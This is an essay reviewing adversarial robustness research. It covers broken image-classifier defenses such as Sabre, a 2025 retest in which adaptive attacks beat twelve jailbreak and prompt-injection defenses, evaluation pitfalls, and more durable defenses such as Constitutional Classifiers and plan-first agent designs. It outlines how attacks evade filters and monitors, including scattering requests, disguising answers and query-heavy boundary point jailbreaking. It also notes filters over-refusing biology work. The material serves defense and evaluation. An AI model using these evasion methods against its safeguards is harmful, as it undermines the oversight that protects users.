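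Tramèr and colleagues followed roughly the same routine for every defense. They read the paper and the code and listed reasons the defense might still fail. If it had many components, they looked for the one or two that mattered. They then chose a loss, searched for inputs that increased it, and used whatever went wrong to design a better attack. Choosing the loss is the hardest part, because a poor one can rise without bringing the attacker any closer to success. In one of the thirteen papers, the designers tested their defense with an attack that tried to fool the detectors for every incorrect category at once, although a real attacker would need to fool only one.

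Breaking these defenses takes skilled people some time. Carlini wrote that four researchers had spent two months on thirteen defenses. AutoAttack, a standard set of automatic attacks, had also been tried on four of the thirteen, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while the researchers succeeded completely.

The next table gives some of the results from 2018 and 2020. The figures are for CIFAR-10, except for random resizing, which was tested on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

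| Defense | Retested | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy after a better attack | Problem with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% | Tried only a few random patterns |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% | Skipped an attack on the whole system as impractical |
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients that the design made useless |
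| Error Correcting Codes | 2020 | 57% | Under 5% | Calculated gradients in a numerically unstable way |
| Mixup Inference | 2020 | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged several failed attacks |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, generative version | 2020 | 55% | 37% | Gave the search a poor goal |

The last two rows show that "broken" covers a range of outcomes. Mixup Inference ended up adding almost nothing to the 42.5% that its underlying model reached without it. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training kept a good part of its claimed accuracy but fell below ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to resist their attacks because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

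The team contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses before publishing. Twelve replied, and all twelve confirmed that the attacks worked.

### Sabre

In 2024, IEEE S&P accepted a paper on Sabre, a defense that filters noise from each input before passing it to a classifier. The designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, showed that the true success rate was 100%.

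One defense paper at IEEE S&P 2024 reported high accuracy on MNIST even when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. Carlini gives the accuracy as about 93% in his paper and as over 60% in a post for general readers, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), where he explains why both figures are impossible. Pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so every pixel is within 0.5 of medium gray. An attacker with this much freedom can turn every picture into the same gray square. Since there are ten digits, no classifier can then be right more than about 10% of the time.

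The designers also reported that Sabre's accuracy on a collection of spoken commands rose from 83.57% with no attack to 95.68% under a 20-step attack. They explained that Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, and so cleans up attacked recordings especially well. Carlini replied that an attacker who left the recordings unchanged would then do more damage than any attack in the paper, which shows how weak those attacks were.

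These resemble warning signs that researchers had published six years earlier. To show how easy they were to spot, Carlini gave GPT-4 a published checklist and a picture of the paper, and asked for one concern about a particular figure or passage. It correctly identified both problems. The designers objected that generative models should not judge research. Carlini had checked the answers, but he had also told the model where to look, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 would have found the problems without that help.

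The cause was a single line of code, in which the designers had wrapped Sabre's filter in a tool that replaces its real gradient with a rough estimate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had introduced this technique in 2018 for attacking defenses that have no useful gradient. Sabre's filter did have one, so the wrapper discarded it and the search failed. Carlini removed the wrapper and reran the designers' own test. Accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and then to zero when the search ran for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to zero.

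The designers accepted that the attack worked and added a step that rounds the pixel values. They told Carlini that this step had always been part of Sabre and that their paper had left it out because it was too minor to describe, although they now relied on it to stop the attack. They had written their own version of rounding to provide a usable gradient, but the gradient pointed away from adversarial examples almost everywhere. After Carlini changed one more line of code, attacks succeeded 21% of the time on MNIST, where the new step turned every pixel black or white. Other researchers had reported 13% in 2017 for the same kind of rounding without Sabre. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded every time, though against a model that Carlini had trained using the designers' code.

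The designers said that this repair was incomplete for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks for the details and asked the conference's program chairs for help. Neither worked, and he published on May 6, 2024. Later that month the designers released another version, with about 300 lines of changes, and a trained model. This version rounded its inputs to eight levels and appeared to reach 90% robust accuracy. On May 27, Carlini again reduced accuracy to zero by switching off the rounding during the attack's search and turning it back on for the final test.

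The two sides also disagreed about what an adaptive attack is. Sabre's designers had written that it was almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, by which they meant that they had run several existing attacks and counted the most effective one for each input. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the scope of their paper. A conference that required add-on defenses to survive adaptive attacks would therefore have to define the term, or authors could meet the requirement by testing only existing attacks, as Sabre's designers did.

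IEEE S&P had also accepted a flawed defense the year before it accepted Sabre. Its designers claimed that attacks would succeed only about 30% of the time even if the attacker could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What this suggests about add-on defenses

The reviewers of the Sabre paper mainly had to judge whether its defense worked, and these security specialists still missed impossible numbers in it. Reviewers of an attack paper have to spend most of their effort on the attack, so they may well look less closely at a filter described in the last two pages.

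None of these studies tested add-on defenses, though, and those could be better for two reasons. People who write attack papers know how to attack, while Sabre's designers never attempted an attack of their own. Attack researchers may also claim less for a filter that is not their main result. The doctoral students could say that their filter stops the emails they tried but that they expect a determined attacker to get past it, which would be accurate and of some use to an operator.

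Requiring attack papers to include a working defense would discourage students from reporting that the filter they built as a defense fails. In 2020, Carlini pointed out that people who have worked on a defense for six months have little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result that they can't publish. The students would have even more to lose under this rule, because breaking their filter would also keep them from publishing the attack.

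Reviewers may not be able to catch every bad defense. Carlini estimated that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defenses, and there were too few people qualified to evaluate them. Some bad defenses would be accepted because no expert reviewed them. If every attack paper also had to contain a defense, the same experts would have many more to check.

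The four re-evaluations are also attack papers, and none proposes a new defense. They offer advice on testing, and Tramèr and colleagues notified the people whose defenses they had broken, so the studies could probably satisfy a rule that required only discussion or notice. A rule that required a new defense from every attack paper would have blocked all four, unless it exempted attacks on published defenses. Without these studies, operators would have been more likely to rely on defenses that did not work.

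### What lasted, and what it costs

Adversarial training has held up best. The designer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it to label the resulting pictures correctly. In the 2018 study, a model trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031. The attackers could not push its accuracy below what its designers had claimed, and the designers had checked their results for all the warning signs. But training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

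Certified defenses come with a proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer on a particular picture. The 2018 study left out two defenses of this sort, so its results don't show how well they hold up. A correct proof rules out successful attacks, which experiments can't do, but only within the threat model it assumes. A proof for small changes to pixel values, for example, doesn't cover rotating the picture. Models built to allow such proofs have also tended to be less accurate on ordinary pictures.

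Adversarial training has improved slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 74%. They trained on 300 million artificial pictures. The usual method, which attacks each picture in ten steps, makes every round of training take about nine times as much computation. They predicted from many smaller models that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of computing power. Reaching that level with current methods would take 25,000 top graphics processors about 3,000 years.

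In a small experiment, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that humans would also reach only about 90% accuracy. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining gap is therefore due to a flaw in the test, and a claim of 98% at this limit would be suspect.

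*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) called making a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 "still an open problem", even though the dataset has tiny images and only ten categories. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking, with ordinary models. The leading CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% accuracy under attack at the usual perturbation limit and 93.6% without an attack. The best ordinary model reached 99.5% without an attack.

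Most of the models give up more than that. Bunzel also compared each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, which gives a fairer idea of what the training itself costs:

| Pictures and usual limit | Average accuracy without an attack | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss against a similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
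| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The loss of accuracy applies to every picture an operator classifies, including those nobody has tampered with. Bunzel notes that defense papers rarely compare accuracy with and without the defense, so a reader who sees 84% accuracy can't tell whether the defense lowered it by two points or ten. A rule requiring defenses could also require this comparison, which would add fairly little work.

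The figures for accuracy under attack may also be slightly too high. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which did not fully break some of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand. This is less of a worry for adversarial training, because it doesn't rely on blocking the attack's search.

### Why this is not a failure rate

Researchers choose which defenses to attack, so these breaks don't show that nearly all defenses fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, and took only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. They reported on every defense they selected, whatever the result. Sabre attracted attention because its figures were impossible.

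The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to a full count because it covered every defense at one conference that met its conditions. The attackers could not reduce the claims for two of the nine defenses, both of which used forms of adversarial training. In 2018, Carlini had counted over 200 defense papers online, and by 2024 he had personally broken more than 30 published defenses. Dividing one number by the other would not give a meaningful failure rate, because nobody knows how many of the rest would survive a serious attempt.

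Acceptance at a leading conference was weak evidence that a defense worked, even after designers began to attack their own defenses. A 2025 retest of twelve language model defenses found the same problem.

### The value of imperfect defenses

Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues on the blog Computer Architecture Today that reviewers are wrong to dismiss a defense because someone can break it. He writes about computer security in general. Attackers differ in skill, money and patience, and a defense that stops only the weaker ones may be worth having if it is cheap. People build houses to keep out petty thieves, and don't usually expect them to survive a nuclear attack. Simple attacks also remain common because better ones are often hard to use. And several broken defenses might work well together.

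This is a strong argument for publishing modest defenses, but it doesn't apply to many of the image defenses. Sethumadhavan would ask whether a new defense improves on the best existing one under the same threat model. k-Winners Take All and the encoding from 2018 both made adversarial training much less effective. Combining defenses has also worked poorly. PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained model. Another defense took a majority vote among three models, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

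Sethumadhavan allows one exception, for advanced attacks that can be automated and used against a large class of systems. The techniques from 2018 come close to this, since they work on whole families of defenses and the researchers published their code. But Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks still had to be adjusted for each defense, so even a bad defense may require some skilled work from an attacker. For Sabre, that work was one line of code. How much protection this gives depends on how scarce the skill is, and software that turns papers into working attacks is making it less scarce.

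In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues object to the threat models. They argue that researchers routinely give the attacker full access to the model and unlimited attempts, then reject any defense that isn't almost perfect. They say reviewers suspect, even without evidence, that a defense hasn't been tested enough, and researchers don't have time to satisfy them before the decision. Researchers therefore have little reason to work on defenses, while reviewers accept attack papers with assumptions that would rarely hold in practice.

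Eykholt and colleagues' main example is an attack presented at USENIX Security in 2023, in which a hospital staff member tries to view a patient's records without triggering a system that detects suspicious access. Even in the version where the attacker has only partial knowledge, they need to know of roughly 24,700 record requests from one week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who worked every day would see about 140. The attacker also needs access to the detection model, which hospitals would be unlikely to give doctors and nurses. Someone with all this could probably find an easier way around the system.

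They recommend defending the whole system as well as the model. An attacker usually has to send a model many unusual requests before finding one that works, and an operator can watch for them. Testing the model alone, with unlimited attempts, can't show the benefit of this kind of defense. The doctoral students could apply the idea without a new classifier by limiting how many messages a stranger can send their email assistant, or by having it report repeated attempts.

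Reviewers who reward impressive numbers can be too strict with defenses and still accept Sabre. Carlini, who has broken more of these defenses than almost anyone, partly agrees that reviewers are too strict. In 2020 he wrote that they were rejecting good papers with narrower threat models because they wanted amazing results against every attacker, and that papers promising such results were wrong. He would let designers choose a realistic threat model, but not which attacks to allow within it. By that standard, a defense against strangers who can send ten emails a day is a legitimate contribution, but a defense against five particular attacks is not.

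*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) combined industry case studies with a survey of research. In the few recorded real attacks, people mostly guessed or used simple tricks. A security company examined web pages that had confused its detector of fraudulent sites and found no evidence of adversarial examples. Yet of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% were about computer vision and 80% used standard test collections. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to consider what an attack costs the attacker and what a defense costs the operator.

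If most attackers use simple methods, a simple filter may stop many of them, and the students' classifier could be useful even though an expert would get past it. But the same finding weakens the case for requiring a defense in every attack paper. An attack that needs full access to a model and thousands of calculations may never be used outside a laboratory, and operators would gain little from a defense against it. The evidence is also from 2022 and earlier, so it is a poor guide to what attackers will do once software can handle the difficult parts for them.

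## Twelve language model defenses tested again in 2025

Published defenses for language models have fared much like the image defenses. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team drawn largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported on twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had claimed attack success rates near zero. The team's attacks got past all twelve defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

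### The twelve defenses

The team picked defenses that work in different ways. Three only change the text the model receives. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, so the model doesn't lose track of the request. RPO uses an automated search to find extra wording that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

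Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks, which is meant to help it also resist attacks that were not among the examples.

Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Each uses a separate model to screen the main model's inputs or outputs. The doctoral students' email classifier is also a filter.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, it is probably following instructions in the text. MELON runs an assistant twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the outside text.

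### The attacks and the results

Four known kinds of attack were enough for Nasr and colleagues. In each, the attacker tries an input, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations, as attacks on image classifiers do. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for progress. Evolutionary search uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth approach relies on people, so the team ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

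For each defense, the team chose the methods it thought most likely to work. It used gradients only against RPO, because small changes in wording affect a language model unpredictably, which makes gradients a poor guide. The attacks were adaptive. In the reinforcement learning runs, for example, the attacking model received the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense. The team also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just exploited flaws in the scoring.

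The table covers nine of the twelve defenses. The designers of MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel reported the earlier figures for those two. The team measured the other earlier figures using a fixed attack from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI assistants, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant's model.

| Defense | Earlier attack success rate | Rate under adaptive attack | AgentDojo tasks completed |
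|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | 73% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Data Sentinel | Near zero | Every case | Not tested |

The other three defenses did no better. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case the team tried against StruQ. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the study's main contributors, had helped design StruQ.

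The fixed attack was weak even against undefended models. It worked 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and never against GPT-5 Mini, so a defense that did nothing would have earned a perfect score on GPT-5 Mini. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against undefended GPT-5 Mini. The attack's success rate without the defense is therefore the first thing to check in a defense paper.

Some of the defenses helped a little. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search budget would have overcome these defenses, but did not test this. PIGuard was the best of the filters on Gemini too, but the assistant completed only 39% of its tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. An operator would probably have to make PIGuard less strict, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that much of the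 protection would then remain.

Keeping MELON's design secret gave it little protection. On a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

As a group, human testers did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, and for each combination at least one person succeeded. This comparison favors the humans, because many of them attempted each combination and the search ran only once. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

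The contest results also give some idea of how much a broken defense can slow attackers. MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%, on GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting.

As with the image studies, these results are not a failure rate, because the team chose which defenses to attack. It also gave the attackers ample computing power and, for the filters, let the search see the filter's confidence score after every attempt. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant gets no such feedback, but could perhaps buy the same product and practice on it. That might not take long, since successful searches typically needed between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defense.

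### Why success is hard to measure

A program can check whether an image classifier mislabeled an image, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the model's answer is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. This is one of the main complaints of Rando and colleagues in a paper they retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for ICML 2026.

In early studies, researchers searched the model's answer for certain phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge the answer. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless. Attackers can also fool judges. If a defense uses a filter that resembles the judge, it may get a nearly perfect score because the filter and the judge miss the same things. Human judges can be wrong too, since someone without expertise can't tell whether bomb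 instructions would work.

Prompt injections are easier to score because a program can check whether the students' assistant forwarded the private mail. The hard part is building a test environment that resembles a real office, with real tools and long chains of actions.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two popular judges on more than five million answers. The judges' results differed by up to 25%, depending on the attack. Errors also add up when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking around 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defense.

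Small test sets are another problem. The usual sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Two equally effective defenses could differ by ten points in such a test.

A perfect score is uncertain too. If a defense stops all *n* attempts, the upper end of the same kind of interval is

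1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

This gives about 1.8% for the students' 200 trials. That rate would be high enough to be useful to an attacker who sends thousands of emails. The formula is also valid only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and an adaptive attacker has good reason to send something different.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests require few resources and are good enough when an effect is large. For example, one team needed only 50 requests to show convincingly that its adaptive attacks worked on leading models. This helps research on attacks more than research on defenses, which has to show that attacks rarely succeed.

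Technical details can change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack on one Llama model in several reasonable ways, varying details such as the number format and the template around the user's message. With a system prompt in place, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A researcher who makes an innocent mistake in setting up an attack will get a lower rate, which will make the defense look better.

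Automated attacks on language models are also much weaker than those on image classifiers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that language model attacks often fail even against models with no defense. A low success rate may therefore be due more to a weak search than to a strong defense. With image defenses, a success rate below 100% for an attack with no limits is a warning sign of a faulty test. That sign doesn't help with language models, because automated attacks often fail even with no limit on the text they can enter.

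Schwinn and colleagues expected that few outsiders would retest language model defenses, because retesting takes so much computation. A standard gradient attack runs the model about 256,000 times for a single harmful request. Nasr and colleagues published their retest eight months later, but they had access to the resources of three leading AI companies. Smaller groups may still lack the computing power.

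People still outperformed simple automated search in 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI, discusses tests in which expert-guided attacks found more universal jailbreaks than automated ones did. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the questions in a dangerous subject. Automated attacks are improving, though. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced a model trained to attack other models, partly because the company's latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests.

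Longer lists of known attacks may not solve the problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more prompt injections left AI agents easier to hijack. A collection of thousands of injections may largely repeat the same attack.

### Defenses that have held up better

Schwinn and colleagues also see an opportunity for defense in the meaning of a chatbot's answers. If an answer explains how to make a nerve agent, a filter can recognize that however strange the question was. An image classifier outputs only a label, which gives a filter almost no evidence of whether someone has tampered with the picture.

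Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked questions and answers with separate classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past that version by scattering a request through harmless material or by having the model disguise its answer, so they built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question.

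This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper first step. In the final version, a very small classifier monitors every conversation by reusing calculations the main model has already made. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two classifiers' scores.

Testers tried to break four versions in exchange for rewards. A flaw counted as high-risk if testers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

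| Version | Computing cost compared with the earlier version | High-risk flaws found | Real user traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| With a cheaper first step | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, and the one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find.

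The cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain than the table suggests. If the earlier and final versions were equally easy to break, and the 14 flaws fell at random across the attempts, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding one or none in the final version. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between tests. Everyone on the team works at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Expert testers outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, though it took a lot of effort and some automated tools.

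Outside tests support part of Anthropic's account. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models in July by estimating what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found progress. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain requests as the other.

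But UK AISI has broken every model it has tested. Its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published a month after Anthropic's results, introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

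The protection is also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The speaker attributes the improvements to effort and investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. An add-on defense in an academic paper would rarely get that kind of investment.

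Besides using computing power, filters can refuse legitimate requests. Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, the refusals may fall mostly on a small group of users, such as biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar work such as virology and toxicology.

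A month earlier, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Blocking it was valuable because this technique had prompted US export controls on the models. But like any test against a fixed attack, the result is weak evidence about how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

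Companies can also look for misuse after the model has answered, which may still catch an attacker who gets one answer past a filter. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each of its own conversations right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These rates are measured against another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. But Anthropic also used the method to discover large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

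For prompt injection, the more promising designs limit what an injected instruction can do. In one family of defenses, which includes CaMeL (2025), the assistant plans its actions before it reads any outside material. If a user asks the students' assistant to summarize today's mail, the plan is to open the messages and write a summary. A hidden instruction to forward the mail to a stranger would fail because the plan doesn't include sending anything, though the hidden text could still make the summary wrong.

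Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. This guarantee comes from the system's structure, so it does not depend on how hard anyone has tried to break it. The same structure also limits what the assistant can do. If a user asks it to "do whatever Anna's email says", it needs to read the email before it can plan anything. Nasr and colleagues write that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness, and they suggest testing them on tasks where the plan depends partly on outside material. Five of the researchers also worked on CaMeL, so they know the design well but are not neutral judges of it.

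### What each form of the requirement would produce

If a conference only requires authors to discuss mitigations, the students could use the retest to write something more useful than "a filter could help". They could explain that filters of this kind have failed against adaptive attacks, and that asking the user before forwarding mail would limit the damage even when an attack gets through.

If a rule required authors to test existing defenses, they could comply by replaying their original attacks, which takes little effort and shows little. To be useful, the rule would have to require them to report the success rate without any filter and to adapt their attacks to each defense. They would not necessarily have to start over each time, since Nasr and colleagues used the same search program against eight of the twelve defenses they tested. Of the requirements that involve experiments, this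 one makes the best use of attack researchers' skills.

Notifying companies about attacks looks more valuable given the defenses that have held up. Anthropic's final system uses the internal calculations of the model it protects, which outsiders usually can't see, and its designers could measure false alarms on real traffic. The students couldn't build such a system for someone else's assistant, but they can tell the company about an attack its filters miss.

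A rule that requires a new defense, without saying how authors must test it, would be easy to satisfy. Many of the twelve defenses were published with results at least as good as those of the students' classifier, but a few dozen adaptive attempts often got past them.

Requiring the defense to survive adaptive attacks would give readers better evidence, but a sound test can take as much work as the attack paper. The students would need automated search and human testers who had not built the classifier. Few doctoral students can pay for a contest with 500 participants or 1,736 hours of expert testing. Nasr and colleagues ask academic researchers only to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand and to release it in a form that others can easily attack. A conference could reasonably require that much, as long as nobody mistook the result for proof that the defense works.

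## Jailbreak papers published with and without a defense

Authors without a tested defense can still help defenders. Of three jailbreak papers from 2026, one came with prompts for testing and training models, one was published after two companies had weeks of private warning, and one measured how well eight models resist known attacks.

### Past2Harm's case for proposing nothing

*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) introduced Past2Harm, which gets image generators to make pictures they should refuse, such as fake newspaper pages. Mukhopadhyay notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submitting the paper, but none had confirmed a fix at the time of writing. The paper came with 100 harmful requests and their reworded versions, which developers could use to test a model or train it to refuse.

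The paper contains no defense, and Mukhopadhyay calls this "a principled choice". Mukhopadhyay argues that publishing an untested defense with a new attack would make the problem look solved. Such a defense could also draw other researchers toward one fix before anyone knew how far the weakness extended. Mukhopadhyay adds that the field gains more from quick disclosure than from a fuller study six months later.

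The first point is fair. If the doctoral students published their email filter with its 3% success rate, some readers would take it for a solution. But the argument applies only to untested defenses. Apart from the delay, it gives no reason to avoid testing a defense, and it gives no reason at all to avoid trying existing ones. Mukhopadhyay ran one of the three image generators, Stable Diffusion XL, on a single graphics processor, and reports that its safety filter checks the finished picture but not the request. Putting a published text filter in front of the generator would have been an obvious experiment.

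Elsewhere in the paper, Mukhopadhyay also offers untested suggestions. Developers could limit the length of conversations, repeat the safety instructions partway through, or insert text that argues against the harmful request. Mukhopadhyay makes these suggestions because the pictures became more harmful until about the sixth turn and less harmful after that, and predicts that a reset after five turns "would substantially reduce the attack's effectiveness".

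The paper's own results make that doubtful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average severity had already reached 0.66 by the fifth turn, compared with 0.71 at the peak. Most of the successful attacks also needed only a few attempts:

| Image generator | Success within 4 attempts | Success within 8 attempts | Success rate in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 88% | 100% |
| Gemini Nano Banana Pro | 55% | 69% | 83% |
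| GPT-Image-2 | 41% | 56% | 67% |

Even with a limit of four attempts, the attack would often work, and the attacker could presumably just start a new conversation. The last column is a separate problem because the abstract gives higher success rates than the detailed results do, and a developer needs a reliable rate from before a fix to tell whether it worked.

An obvious reply to the "principled choice" is that authors can label a defense as preliminary. Mukhopadhyay does this for one suggestion, the inserted counterarguments, by calling it a testable hypothesis, but doesn't do it for the prediction about resets. A reviewer could have asked for "might" in place of "would" there, a much smaller demand than a new defense. But a company that copies a filter from a code repository may never read the caveats in the paper, and labeling a defense as preliminary doesn't address the worry about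 drawing everyone toward one fix.

An earlier paper on the same weakness did include a defense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion described the problem in text models, then retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of the right refusals and concluded that this kind of defense was feasible. Developers could learn from the result what their training data lacked. Two years later, Mukhopadhyay found the weakness in image generators. Companies may never have used the fix, or it may not carry over from text to pictures. Still, the earlier result gives developers some reason to think that training on the 100 pairs of requests would help, so the pairs are more useful than the phrase "no defense" suggests.

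### What Boundary Point Jailbreaking gave the companies and the public

UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking on February 17, 2026. According to UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had at least six weeks' notice, and by the announcement both had developed mitigations for this particular attack and were still working with the institute to test their defenses. Six weeks is not long for this work, since a researcher at a leading company had needed several weeks just to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

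The public got less, but still a fair amount. An appendix to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* lists three early findings from Anthropic:

- Filters that read a model's internal calculations may resist the attack better than filters that read text.
- Training a filter on successful attack strings may help it catch new ones.
- Switching at random between two similar filters may work better than using either alone.

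There are no measurements, and each finding is hedged with "may". This is roughly what an honestly labeled preliminary defense looks like. A company that builds filters can use it to decide what to try first, and is unlikely to think the problem is solved.

The institute's main advice was to monitor many requests together as well as judging each one separately, because the attack requires so many queries. Defeating Anthropic's filter took about 660,000 queries and $330, and defeating OpenAI's took about 800,000 queries and $210. The filters flagged many of those queries. The researchers used accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans, but an ordinary customer who set off so many alarms would probably lose access. A defender can use these figures without knowing how to carry out the attack.

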